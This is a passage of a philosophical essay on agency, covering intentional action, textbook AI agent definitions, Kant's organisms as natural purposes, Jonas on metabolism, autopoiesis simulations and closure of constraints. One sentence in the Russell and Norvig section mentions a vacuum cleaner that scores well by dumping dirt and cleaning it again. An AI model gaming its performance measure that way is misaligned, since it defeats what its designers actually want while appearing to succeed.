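# What makes something an agent? Organic unity, complex adaptive systems and the case of artificial agents

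## What separates an agent from a thing that merely moves?

An agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Someone acts when they jump off a wall but not when the wind blows them off it, even though their body falls the same way in both cases. Philosophers have long tried to explain this difference. Biologists now ask the same question about a bacterium that swims towards food, and computer scientists routinely call a program that carries out tasks on its own an "agent".

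Two bodies of theory offer accounts of agency, or something close to it, that don't start from human thought. In one, an agent is a living whole that produces and maintains itself and acts to survive. The other, the study of complex adaptive systems, explains adaptive behaviour by the interactions of many simple parts. Both respond to older definitions that are too narrow or too wide.

### Acting on intentions

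In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that acts on something else. Acid acts on metal and the moon acts on the tides, so agents are virtually everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, which owes most to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. They explained action through intention. On their view, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar was still your action, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

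Anscombe and Davidson also held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. In Davidson's early version, a reason is a desire paired with a belief, such as wanting the room to be bright and believing that pressing the switch will make it so. Many philosophers now add intentions as a third kind of mental state, since plans guide behaviour over days and years in a way that passing desires do not.

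Davidson's further step gives the standard theory, on which something is an intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is needed to exclude cases like one Davidson imagined, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on the rope below. The thought of letting go so unnerves the climber that the grip loosens by itself. A suitable mental state has caused a suitable movement, but the climber has not acted. How to rule out such cases remains the theory's most persistent internal problem, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a separate entry on action, still calls the causal approach possibly the most widely accepted one.

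Bacteria raise a different problem for the standard theory. A desire is a desire for something, so the theory requires an agent to have states that represent the world, and to be able to combine them in reasoning. Davidson thought that only creatures with language can do this. Others think some animals can too, but hardly anyone attributes beliefs to a single cell. If the standard theory is an account of all agency, a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is no more an agent than a pollen grain drifting in a pond.

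Defenders can fairly reply that the theory describes only intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds, but this doesn't explain what the simpler kinds are. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that the whole approach has this problem, because starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary. One well-known attempt at such an account, by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, requires an agent to be a distinct individual that is the source of its own activity and has a norm to meet.

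Machines raise a different difficulty, because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has them if ascribing them is a good way to predict what it does (he calls this taking the "intentional stance"). On that view, there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't have them. Most defenders of the standard theory also require inner states that actually represent things, but philosophers have no agreed account of what makes a state represent. On their view, we can't determine whether a machine acts without first settling that question.

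### Sensing and acting

Researchers in artificial intelligence could not wait, and they adopted a definition that asks nothing about minds. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's best-known textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. They call each input a percept. If P* is the set of all possible histories of percepts and A the set of available actions, a function

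f : P* → A

describes the agent's behaviour completely, by assigning an action to every history. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square.

This definition does not include a goal. An agent whose table of percepts and actions was filled in at random would still be an agent, though a bad one. How good an agent is depends on a separate performance measure, which a designer typically chooses. A rational agent, in Russell and Norvig's sense, selects the action it can expect to score best on that measure, given its percepts and initial knowledge. The measure needs to be chosen carefully, because a vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up can score very well by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

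A thermostat fits the definition. Its percept is the temperature, its actions are switching the heater on and off, and its function returns "on" whenever the latest reading falls below the set point. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli drawn from the book, lists thermostats beside humans and robots. In the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth also credit the thermostat with preferences, such as a pleasant room, but grant that it arguably does not know them. They add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer.

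Even a pocket calculator qualifies as an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, since one can describe it as choosing to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =". They reply that such a description would not help anybody understand calculators, and that their notion is "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. That is sensible for an engineer, but it means the definition cannot separate agents from things that merely move, because on this reading whether to call something an agent depends partly on what the person describing it hopes to learn.

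Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every program is an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. Their stricter definition also requires an agent to be part of its environment, to act over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect by its actions what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its next input and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker that someone runs after finishing a document does not qualify either, but one that corrects the text as the writer types might qualify.

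Franklin and Graesser's definition also counts the thermostat and the bacterium as agents. "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes," they conceded. The definition's weak point is the phrase "own agenda", because they count goals built in by a designer as the system's own. A bacterium's goals, if it has any, do not come from a designer. Philosophers call a goal *intrinsic* if it arises from the system's own organisation and *derived* if a designer or user supplies it. Much of the disagreement over artificial agents is about whether derived goals are enough for agency.

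### Four concepts and two motives

Definitions of an agent vary widely. *Mind Everywhere* counts any system able to promote its goals, so a cell or a social group can be an agent. *Biological Agency*, a proposed taxonomy of agents, reserves the word for conscious organisms that strive to make their situation more to their liking, which excludes thermostats, computers and even mosquitoes. People who disagree this much may mean different things by the word.

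The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha gives the most useful classification in *The Concept of the Agent in Biology*, which distinguishes four concepts of an agent in use.

The *minimal* concept requires only that a thing does something, rather than having something happen to it. Okasha takes the contrast from Fred Dretske. A rat is behaving when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw. The immediate cause must lie inside the thing itself. Beating hearts and dividing cells meet this condition, as do many machines. A species does not, because extinction happens to it when its members die.

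In artificial intelligence, an *intelligent* agent is one that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A plant that grows towards the light is an example.

The idea of a *rational* agent, one that makes consistent choices, comes from economics. For instance, if such an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If its choices are consistent, we can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that the agent always acts as if it were picking the option with the highest utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, so a butterfly choosing a plant to lay its eggs on could qualify. Experimenters have tested whether rats, pigeons and insects choose consistently.

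The *intentional* agent of the standard theory is one whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions, such as a person who turns on the light in order to see.

Okasha separates two motives for talking about agents, and the concept a writer needs depends on the motive. Some think that organisms really are agents, and that this sets them apart from rocks and also from organs, ecosystems and species. This claim is about what organisms do now, so it would apply equally to an organism made in a laboratory. Others find it helpful to treat organisms *as if* they were agents when explaining how their behaviour evolved. A biologist may say that a mother rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it. This description can convey why natural selection favoured the behaviour even if the rat knows no such thing.

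The as-if motive goes well with the intentional or the rational concept. For the claim that organisms really are agents, Okasha judges the intelligent concept the closest fit, but it lets in too much: single cells within a body, and the vertebrate immune system, also sense and respond flexibly. None of the four picks out organisms in particular. What they all miss, Okasha suggests, is autonomy, by which biologists mean roughly that an organism governs and sustains itself. (Russell and Norvig use the same word for something else, an agent's reliance on its own percepts over its designer's prior knowledge.)

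James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, in a critique also titled *Biological agency*, reject as theoretically unsound the claim that physiological mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms. That claim is a strong one, though, and a person could reject it while still holding that organisms are agents and that mechanisms explain their agency.

### Living wholes and interacting parts

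The first of the two accounts sets out to say what autonomy is. It begins from the thought that an organism is an *organic unity*, a whole whose parts exist and work as they do because of one another and of the whole. The heart pumps the blood that feeds the muscle of the heart. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), who take their cue from a passage in Kant, describe living systems as sets of constituents that produce and maintain each other, so that together they produce and maintain the system. An organism of this kind has something at stake in what it does, because some of its activities keep it in existence and others do not. Defenders of the account look there for *normativity*, a standard by which behaviour can succeed or fail. (G. E. Moore's "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts, belong to the theory of value and are another matter.)

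The second account starts from the parts. A *complex adaptive system* consists of many interacting components, such as traders in a market, that respond to what is near them and keep or drop habits according to how well those habits work. The whole system can adapt to its circumstances even though no component has a picture of the whole. Such a system need not be alive. Writers in this field tend to call the components "agents" from the outset, so their theories explain what agents do together better than what makes each of them an agent.

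*Self-organisation* and *self-maintenance* are easily confused. A system self-organises when local interactions produce an ordered pattern without a plan or a controller. It maintains itself when its own activity helps sustain the conditions it needs to continue existing. A snow crystal self-organises as water molecules settle into a six-sided pattern, but it does not maintain itself, since the finished crystal does nothing to keep the air cold.

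Other cases are harder to classify. If an experimenter half-submerges small chromium spheres in oil and applies a high voltage, the spheres gather into branching trees that last only while the voltage is on. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* presents these trees and some moving droplets as non-living things that achieve a basic form of self-preservation. Mossio and Bich (2014) regard it as an open controversy whether such systems, which hold their shape only while energy flows through them, determine themselves in any sense.

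### Five test cases

The thermostat is the simplest device that meets the textbook definition of an agent, because it senses, it acts, and its actions change what it senses next. An old-fashioned thermostat uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, so its "sensing" may be nothing more than bending. The occupants of the house choose the target temperature, and if the room stays cold, they suffer and the thermostat is unaffected.

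A **candle flame** has no sensor, but unlike the thermostat, it helps to maintain itself. Its heat vaporises wax and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste, which keeps the flame hot enough to go on burning. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, which sets out the philosopher Mark Bickhard's theory, treats the flame as a self-maintaining process, though a severely limited one. Yet as Villalobos and Ward (2015) observe in *Living Systems*, nobody says that a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. Anyone who bases agency on self-maintenance therefore has to explain what the flame lacks. People who try to define life face the same problem, and their usual answer is that fire only dissipates energy, while life uses energy to create order. *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system* finds that answer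 unsatisfying, because living things also dissipate energy once their surroundings are counted, and a whirl of fire is ordered too.

A swimming bacterium uses a rotary motor to turn a tail-like filament several hundred times a second, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026). Counterclockwise rotation drives the cell forward by ten or more times its length each second, and clockwise rotation makes it tumble and set off in a new direction. The cell works its way towards food by tumbling less often while conditions are improving. This control mechanism is hardly more elaborate than a thermostat, which joins a sensor to a two-position switch. But the cell also builds the motor, using the food it reaches. Opinions differ on which of these facts should count towards agency. Barandiaran and colleagues accept bacteria as agents, while Okasha notes that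 the philosopher Tyler Burge wants even a minimal notion of agency to exclude them.

It is unclear where to look for the agent in an ant colony. Ants forage, dig and tend the brood, and the colony as a whole finds food and moves its nest, though no ant has a plan for all this. Evan Thompson, whom Villalobos and Ward quote, classes the colony with cells and human beings as a unity that determines itself, unlike a bank machine, which people control from outside through its design. But a species also consists of many organisms, and according to Okasha a species does not even behave. Something about how the ants interact would have to distinguish a colony from a species. A similar question arises for Sumpy, a program that looks after a file system. Its parts separately move through the files, compress them, back them up and put the program to sleep when the computer is busy. Franklin and Graesser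 class Sumpy as both one agent and several.

The last case is a **software agent built on a language model**, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a task and a record of events so far, and produces text. A surrounding program carries out any commands in that text, such as searching the web or running code, and adds the results to the record. Then the model runs again. The agent easily meets the sensing-and-acting definition, with file contents and network messages as percepts and new files and messages as actions. It also produces plans and reasons in words, and people rely heavily on such words when they attribute intentions to one another. However, its task usually comes from a user, and other people supply the electricity and maintain the hardware. They can switch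 everything off for a month without damaging the stored program, then restart it from a copy.

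## In what sense is an organism a whole and not an assembly of parts?

Living things are more than the sum of their parts, as people often say, but so are some nonliving things. Kesić (2026), in *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*, finds this principle in many theories of complexity. A standard example in that field is a layer of fluid heated from below, whose motion changes from haphazard to orderly circulation above a certain temperature difference. A watch also fits the principle, because its wheels and springs can tell the time only when they are put together. If organisms are wholes in some special sense, we need a stricter account of that sense.

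### The tree and the watch

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave an answer in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He wanted to understand things whose inner make-up seems to call for a purpose, whether or not they are useful to anything else. He set usefulness aside because, for example, sandy soil suits pine trees, but it doesn't follow that the sand exists for the sake of the pines.

Suppose someone in an apparently uninhabited country finds a regular hexagon in the sand. Wind, waves or animals might have made it by accident, but this seems so unlikely that the finder will conclude that somebody with the idea of a hexagon drew it. Kant calls such a thing a purpose, meaning that we can explain its form only by supposing that a concept of it guided its making. Organisms show the same unlikely order, but they are products of nature, whereas the hexagon is a product of art. Kant says provisionally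 that a *natural purpose* must be "both cause and effect of itself".

Kant's example is a tree, which produces itself in three ways. It produces other trees of the same kind, so the species is continually its own cause and effect. It also produces itself as an individual when it grows, because it converts what it takes in and builds itself from the material it has made, whereas a sandbank grows when more sand lands on it. Finally, the parts of a tree preserve one another. The tree produces leaves, and the leaves sustain the tree, which dies if it loses them repeatedly. A bud grafted on to a different kind of tree still grows into its own kind, so Kant thinks we could regard every twig as a separate tree living on the rest like a parasite.

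"Cause and effect of itself" is an inexact phrase, as Kant admits. Ordinary causes run in one direction, so that if one thing produces another, the second cannot also have produced the first. The exception we know best is deliberate action. A house brings in rent, but the thought of the rent was what led someone to build the house. Kant needed something like this loop in a thing that nobody planned, and he laid down two requirements for it:

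1. The parts must be possible, in their existence and their form, only through their relation to the whole.
2. The parts must combine into a whole by being cause and effect of one another's form.

A watch meets the first requirement, since a wheel of that shape would be made only for a watch. It fails the second, because one wheel can move another but cannot produce it. Each wheel is there for the sake of the others, Kant writes, "but it does not exist by their means". The watchmaker produced them all. Nor can a watch produce other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. A machine therefore has only the power to move, while an organism also has what Kant calls formative power, by which it organises the materials it takes in.

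Organisms and assemblies are both wholes whose parts work for one another, as the parts of every well-designed machine do. An organism differs from an assembly because its parts also make one another.

### A guide for judgment

Kant argued that organisms are natural purposes, but he declined to say that there really are purposes in nature. He described judgment as the faculty "for thinking the particular under the universal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). Sometimes we have a general law and apply it to a case, and sometimes we have only the case and must look for a law that would make sense of it. Kant called the second activity reflective judgment, and he thought the concept of a natural purpose belonged there. The concept is *regulative*, a guide to investigation, rather than *constitutive*, a part of our knowledge of the object.

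One of his reasons is that we know of no cause that works as an organism does. If we compare nature to an artist, we put the organiser outside the organism, but an organism organises itself. We could suppose instead that matter is alive, but Kant defines matter as lifeless. Adding a soul doesn't help either. If the soul uses an organised body as its instrument, we still haven't explained the organisation, and if it builds the body, it is again an artist outside the organism. Moss and Newman describe the dilemma as a choice between a mind present throughout nature and a designer beyond it, a choice Kant avoided by treating purpose as a matter of method.

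Kant's other reason is that nobody can show that mechanical causes are unable to produce an organism, because we don't understand nature deeply enough to know what they can do. He thought we could prove neither that mechanical laws can account for the production of all material things nor that they cannot account for some. These claims contradict each other as descriptions of the world, but they are compatible as rules for research. A biologist can push mechanical explanation as far as it will go and still ask what an organ is for. Anatomists who dissect an animal assume that every part of it has a purpose, and this helps them find out how it works.

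Section 75 of the same *Critique* distinguishes the claim that only a cause acting on intentions could produce certain things from the claim that, given the peculiar character of our minds, we can make sense of those things only by thinking of such a cause.

Kant also denied that there could ever be a Newton who explained even a blade of grass without reference to purposes. Many people think Darwin was that Newton. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) distinguishes two problems here. The first is how such intricate structures could come to exist at all, which natural selection is widely held to have answered. The second is how the living ones among them come to grow, repair themselves and pursue goals. An organism's ancestry does not by itself explain how its parts are related now.

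### Keeping a form by changing matter

The German philosopher Hans Jonas approached the present organisation of organisms by asking what makes a thing the same thing over time. In *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, he says that a particle of matter is the same one that was somewhere else a minute ago if an unbroken series of positions connects the two places. The particle doesn't have to do anything to remain itself.

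A living thing remains itself only by continually taking in matter from its surroundings, building it into its body and getting rid of other matter. If this exchange stopped for good, it would die. The identity of a living being is therefore, in Jonas's words, "its own incessant production". He describes this as a reversal in the relation between form and matter. A lump of clay remains the same clay when its shape changes, whereas an organism keeps its form while its matter changes. For Jonas, the form still cannot exist without matter, since at every moment an organism is the form of some particular matter. The organism is free to change its matter, but it has to keep doing so to stay alive.

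Artefacts can also outlast their materials, but people have to replace the parts. Nahas gives the usual view that a knife gets its purpose from whoever made it or uses it. Its identity depends on people in a similar way. If a cook replaces the blade of a favourite knife and later the handle, whether it is still the same knife depends on what the cook and others care about, not on anything the knife does.

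Exchanging matter isn't enough to distinguish an organism, though, because a candle flame also keeps roughly the same shape while its matter changes. In a later manuscript, *Organism and Freedom*, Jonas allowed that waves and flames have continuity of form and argued that an organism needs an inner identity behind its form. That idea is rather obscure, and Kant's second requirement seems to me a clearer way to separate the cases, because a cell makes the enzymes and membranes it depends on, while a flame doesn't make its wick or wax.

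Some parts of organisms seem to keep their matter, which raises the opposite problem. In an appendix, Jonas treated DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals as exceptions to metabolism. Dheur and Saupe, in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, reject the exception and think it conflicts with his general line of thought. Cells cut out and replace damaged stretches of DNA, and a nerve cell that lasts a lifetime keeps renewing its proteins. Even if some molecule kept the same matter from birth to death, it could still belong to the whole, provided that the other parts protected it and it helped to maintain them.

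### From a maxim to a fact

*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) combines the ideas of Kant and Jonas with a theory from biology. In the early 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had described the living cell as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because its chemical reactions make a membrane that keeps those reactions together. Weber and Varela think that Kant anticipated this definition almost literally, but he had no science of self-organisation to explain how matter could organise itself in this way. Jonas had no such science either, but he did have a reason for taking the purposes of organisms to be real.

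That reason starts from our own case. A scientist is first a living being who wants to go on living, and so knows at first hand what it is to have a purpose. Scientists can then recognise the same striving in other creatures, even in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Kant had held that only a mind unlike ours, one that grasped wholes directly, could reconcile purpose with mechanism. Weber and Varela reply that we do have this kind of insight, because we are living bodies. They conclude that purposiveness is "an empirical feature of an organism".

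The obvious objection is that they have turned a maxim of judgment into a claim about nature. Kant could accept all their biology, and agree that we cannot help seeing the bacterium as striving, but still ask how they know it does. Villalobos and Ward similarly accuse Jonas of projecting human experience onto other organisms in defiance of science.

Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, defend Jonas against the charge of defying science. Scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a rule of method, not because they have discovered that there are none. Moreover, anyone who argues that there are no purposes has the purpose of convincing an audience. Hverven and Netland grant that this argument establishes purposes only in human beings. To extend purposes to other living things, they appeal to our shared evolutionary history, which makes it implausible that purpose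 began with us, and to our experience of meeting other living things. The appeal to experience has some force for a dog but much less for a bacterium, which most of us have seen only in diagrams.

A better defence is that Kant warned against positing a cause that acts on intentions, and Weber and Varela posit no such cause. They say only that organisms produce themselves, and that having a purpose follows from this. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends a similar approach by later theorists, who define biological purpose in terms of an organisation that maintains and determines itself. The drawback is that "purpose" no longer means what it did for Kant, who thought of a purpose as the product of a concept.

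The parts of a cell make and maintain one another. This is ordinary biochemistry, and Weber and Varela concede that most biochemists study the process entirely from the outside, without crediting the cell with a point of view. The further claim that the cell therefore has a purpose of its own is much more disputed. An organism can be a whole made of mutually producing parts even if that claim is false.

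Weber and Varela say that a many-celled organism is not autopoietic in the way that a cell is, and that it inherits its autonomy through its nervous system. This account is hard to apply to trees, which have no nervous system, yet Kant used a tree as his example of an organism.

### A ship, a heart and a robot

According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they rotted. The ship kept its form while its matter changed, as an organism does, but it needed carpenters to replace its parts. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone saving the old planks and putting them back together, which leaves two candidates for the original ship. A museum might prefer the old timber and a captain the ship still at sea, and it is hard to see what besides such interests could decide between them. If someone built a second dog from all the atoms that a dog had shed over ten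 years, the first dog would still clearly be the original, because it has been breathing and eating all along.

Self-production leaves some questions about identity open. When a bacterium divides, both daughter cells carry on the parent's activity equally well. At most one could be the parent, and Jonas's account gives no basis for choosing between them. The contrast with ships also depends on where we draw the ship's boundary. A ship that carries its own carpenters, timber and tools maintains itself rather well if we count the crew as part of it.

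It seems more sensible to read "produce" in Kant's second requirement as including continual upkeep. If parts had to owe their origin to one another, a transplanted heart would always be a foreign component, because the recipient's body did not make it. But the recipient's blood soon feeds the heart, and the heart pumps that blood to the organs that maintain the blood. If upkeep counts, the heart can become part of a new whole, as the grafted bud does. A pacemaker, by contrast, keeps the heart beating in time, but the body neither makes it nor recharges its battery, and a surgeon has to replace it when it runs down. In Kant's terms, it is like a wheel in a watch. A person with a pacemaker is still an organism, so an organism can include a few parts that are merely assembled.

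A machine that repairs itself would lack one of the defects Kant found in the watch. A robot might detect a worn wheel and fit a spare. If the spare came from a factory, the robot has only taken over the mechanic's job, and its parts still do not make one another. A more capable robot might make its own wheels from raw materials, along with the tools that make the wheels and the arm that holds the tools. Kant says that artificial instruments can never do this. But his second requirement concerns how the parts are related, and this robot would appear to meet it, even though its designers' idea of the whole explains how the first one came to exist.

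Jonas might answer that the robot, unlike an animal, could stop all activity and still exist. But clinics freeze human embryos for years, with their metabolism at a standstill, and some develop normally after thawing. Taken literally, Jonas's account implies that a frozen embryo has ceased to exist as a living being. The natural fix is to require only that a living thing be able to resume producing itself. Under that requirement, a robot or software agent that people can switch off and restart could still be a whole, provided its parts make and maintain one another while it runs. Today's software agents don't meet this condition, because they depend on people for hardware and power.

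## How can a network of processes produce and maintain itself?

Molecules in a bacterium help produce one another, but none produces itself. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, assemble its enzymes, which are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Some of those reactions supply material for new ribosomes. An enzyme can therefore help make a ribosome that later builds other enzyme molecules, so no molecule has to exist before it is made. Since the 1950s, researchers have developed several theories to specify how such a circular process must be arranged.

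### A membrane on a grid

The best known of these theories is autopoiesis, which Weber and Varela joined to the ideas of Kant and Jonas. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which take part in the same network and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. A cell's membrane, for example, separates its network from the surroundings. Most machines are *allopoietic*, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. A ribosome is also allopoietic because its own operation doesn't assemble it, even though it contains proteins that ribosomes made.

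Reproduction is not part of the definition. Their reason is that a thing must exist as a unit before it can reproduce, so an account of life should first explain the unit. (A mule is no less alive for being sterile.)

To show that autopoiesis could arise from simple parts, Varela, Maturana and Uribe programmed a small artificial world. It is a grid, and each position is either empty or holds a particle of substrate (S), a catalyst (K) or a link (L). Three reactions can occur:

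- Production: K + 2S → K + L
- Bonding: L + L → L–L, and so on into longer chains
- Decay: L → 2S

The catalyst turns two neighbouring substrate particles into a link and stays unchanged. Links join into unbranched chains. Each link, bonded or free, has the same small chance of decaying at every time step.

The particles also move at random, except for bonded links, which stay in place. Substrate can pass through a single layer of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. If a chain happens to close around a catalyst, substrate drifts in and the catalyst turns it into links, which accumulate because they cannot get out. When a link in the membrane decays, one of the free links inside has a good chance of drifting into the gap and bonding to the broken ends. The membrane therefore holds in the catalyst and free links that keep it in repair.

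A membrane lasts only if it is repaired faster than it decays. The smallest membrane, a closed chain with some space inside, has about ten links, and no structure lasted unless each link's chance of decay was less than about 0.01 per step. At 0.01, all ten links survive a given step with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the membrane breaks about once every ten steps. A longer chain breaks more often, which limits how large a lasting membrane can be.

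The program's rules refer only to single particles and their neighbours, not to a membrane as a whole, so the membrane organises itself as well as maintaining itself. If someone halts the program while the membrane is intact, every particle keeps its place, but Varela, Maturana and Uribe no longer count the result as autopoietic. They compare it to a crystal, which is defined by spatial relations alone.

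### A missing rule

McMullin (1997) compared the simulation's published algorithm with its published results and found significant discrepancies. McMullin and Varela (1997) then built a new version of the model and found that it needed an interaction the 1974 paper had not described, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. They rediscovered it only by examining unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

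According to von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, the missing rule inhibits bonding between two links if either is next to a link that already has both its bonds. Without this rule, the free links inside a cell tend to bond to one another. Bonded links cannot move, so the cell fills up with useless fragments and has no free links left to plug a gap.

The omission doesn't refute the theory, because membranes do repair themselves once the rule is included. But it shows that self-repair depends on rather particular properties of the parts. Varela, Maturana and Uribe recognized this when they listed specific interactions, bonding, mobility and decay as indispensable, but they left out this rule.

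A more basic objection is that no reaction in the model produces the catalyst. Their paper ends with a six-step test for autopoiesis, and the last step makes an exception for permanent components that the system doesn't make but needs to make others. Von Kamp objects that this exception contradicts the circular production central to the definition, and concludes that the cells in the original model are not autopoietic. Cells in von Kamp's extended version, which can reproduce, qualify.

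Later models include growth and reproduction as well as repair. In *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023), simulated particles with two different ends gathered into curved clumps and then formed closed vesicles, some with a catalyst trapped inside. A separate simulation began with a finished vesicle near a supply of raw material, which then grew, repaired itself and reproduced.

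### Making catalysts from food

For a network to make its own catalysts, no single molecule has to catalyse its own production. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman studied *collectively autocatalytic sets*, in which the molecules catalyse one another's production. A set of reactions is of this kind if it meets two conditions:

1. Every reaction has a catalyst among the molecules that take part in the set.
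2. Starting from "food", which the surroundings supply freely, the reactions can build every ingredient they use.

Here is a small invented example in which the food consists of two molecules, *a* and *b*, that can join into strings.

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| a + b → ab | bb |
| b + b → bb | aab |
| a + ab → aab | ab |

Each catalyst in the right-hand column is the product of some reaction in the left-hand column, so the first condition holds. The only ingredient that isn't food is *ab*, which the set makes from food, so the second holds too. If we delete any one reaction, the other two lose a catalyst or ingredient they need. Without *aab*, for instance, nothing catalyses the production of *bb*, and without *bb*, nothing catalyses the production of *ab*.

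The set can start even though none of its three catalysts is food, because a catalyst only speeds up a reaction that can happen without it. If *a* and *b* occasionally join unaided, two molecules of *ab* are enough to make the first *aab*, one as an ingredient and the other as the catalyst, and the rest can follow. According to von Kamp, Kauffman argued that a modern cell's metabolism is extremely unlikely to have arisen spontaneously, but that some collectively autocatalytic set is reasonably likely to form in a varied enough mixture of chain-like molecules with catalytic properties.

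In open water, though, the molecules of an autocatalytic set would drift apart. *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (McMullin, 2000) describes autopoiesis roughly as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". A pore in a rock might hold the molecules together, but an autopoietic network has to produce its own container. The container also lets us count individuals. Two droplets with identical chemistry are two systems because each has its own membrane, while the same molecules poured into one pond would mix into a single batch.

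A container creates a further problem, because it has to grow in step with its contents. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti addressed this in the *chemoton*, a model cell with three coupled parts. A chemical cycle turns food into more of its own molecules and produces building blocks for the other two parts, a template molecule and a membrane. Copying the template releases a by-product that the cell needs to finish its membrane molecules, so the membrane cannot grow faster than the template is copied. Once everything has doubled, geometry favours division. A sphere with twice the surface has about 2.8 times the volume, but the contents have only doubled, so the membrane is too large for one full sphere and exactly large enough for two of the original size.

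The American theorist Robert Rosen looked at the same circle more abstractly. In his *metabolism-repair systems*, which date from 1958, a metabolism f turns materials A into products B:

f : A → B

The enzymes that perform f wear out, so the system needs a repair process that uses some of B to make f again. The repair process also wears out, and giving each repairer its own repairer would create an endless series. Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions the products of the metabolism can supply the function that renews the repair process, so the series forms a loop.

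Rosen put this in terms borrowed from Aristotle. The materials that go into a product are its *material cause*, and whatever turns them into the product is its *efficient cause*. An organism gets materials from outside, but according to Rosen it produces all the efficient causes at work within it, and every material system that does so is an organism. (He also held that no computer could fully simulate such a system, which is a separate and much more disputed claim.)

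### Channelling a process without being used up

Rosen's account doesn't say how to recognise an efficient cause under a microscope. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, make this complaint and propose that the efficient causes in an organism are its *constraints*. They define a constraint relative to a process and a length of time. Suppose a process turns A into B. Then C is a constraint on the process at time scale τ if and only if:

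1. at time scale τ, C makes a difference to how the process produces B; and
2. those aspects of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process, at the same time scale τ.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the transport of oxygen. They bring it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse. The vessels keep their shape during the time blood takes to circulate once, although the body may grow new ones over months. An enzyme is likewise a constraint on the reaction it catalyses. It changes briefly when it binds to a molecule, and it falls apart after many reactions, but at the end of any one reaction it is the same as at the start. Sugar is not a constraint on its own digestion, because digestion uses it up.

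A constraint gives the process neither matter nor energy. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which sets the blood in motion. The energy comes from chemical stores in the heart's muscle cells, which each beat depletes. The heart's structure stays the same from beat to beat and directs the release of energy so that it pushes blood. Most constraints act on processes that would be possible without them. A reaction might happen without its enzyme, for example, but it would take centuries.

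A sloping board constrains the path of a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling doesn't produce or maintain the board. Kauffman described how an organism differs, starting from the chemist Peter Atkins's idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Gunpowder burning in the open produces heat and noise, but in a cannon the barrel directs the expanding gas so that it drives out a cannonball. Making the barrel also takes work. In Kauffman's *work-constraint cycle*, constraints channel energy into work, and the work rebuilds the constraints.

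A bacterium closes this cycle, unlike an ordinary engine, which relies on people's work to make its cylinder. Some of the bacterium's enzymes break down sugar in small steps and capture part of the energy in a molecule called ATP. The cell uses ATP to prepare amino acids for its ribosomes, which join them into proteins, including new copies of these enzymes.

The cycle needs a supply of energy from outside. The constraints keep decaying, rebuilding them takes work, and every conversion of energy into work loses some of it as heat. A bacterium in a sealed, insulated box would eventually use up whatever it could live on, however well its parts supported one another. "Closure" therefore means that the constraints depend on one another, not that the system is isolated. The 1974 simulation omits this need for energy. Its links decay into substrate and its catalyst turns the substrate back into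 links forever without fuel, which no real chemistry could do.

### Four constraints in a cell

Montévil and Mossio build their definition of closure from the idea of one constraint depending on another. A constraint C₁ depends on C₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces or maintains the features that C₁ needs to do its work. The dependence is *direct* if, for at least one of those features, no later process also contributes to maintaining it. A set of constraints has closure if:

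1. each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other;
2. each constraint in the set has at least one other that depends on it; and
3. the set does not split into two separate sets that each meet conditions 1 and 2.

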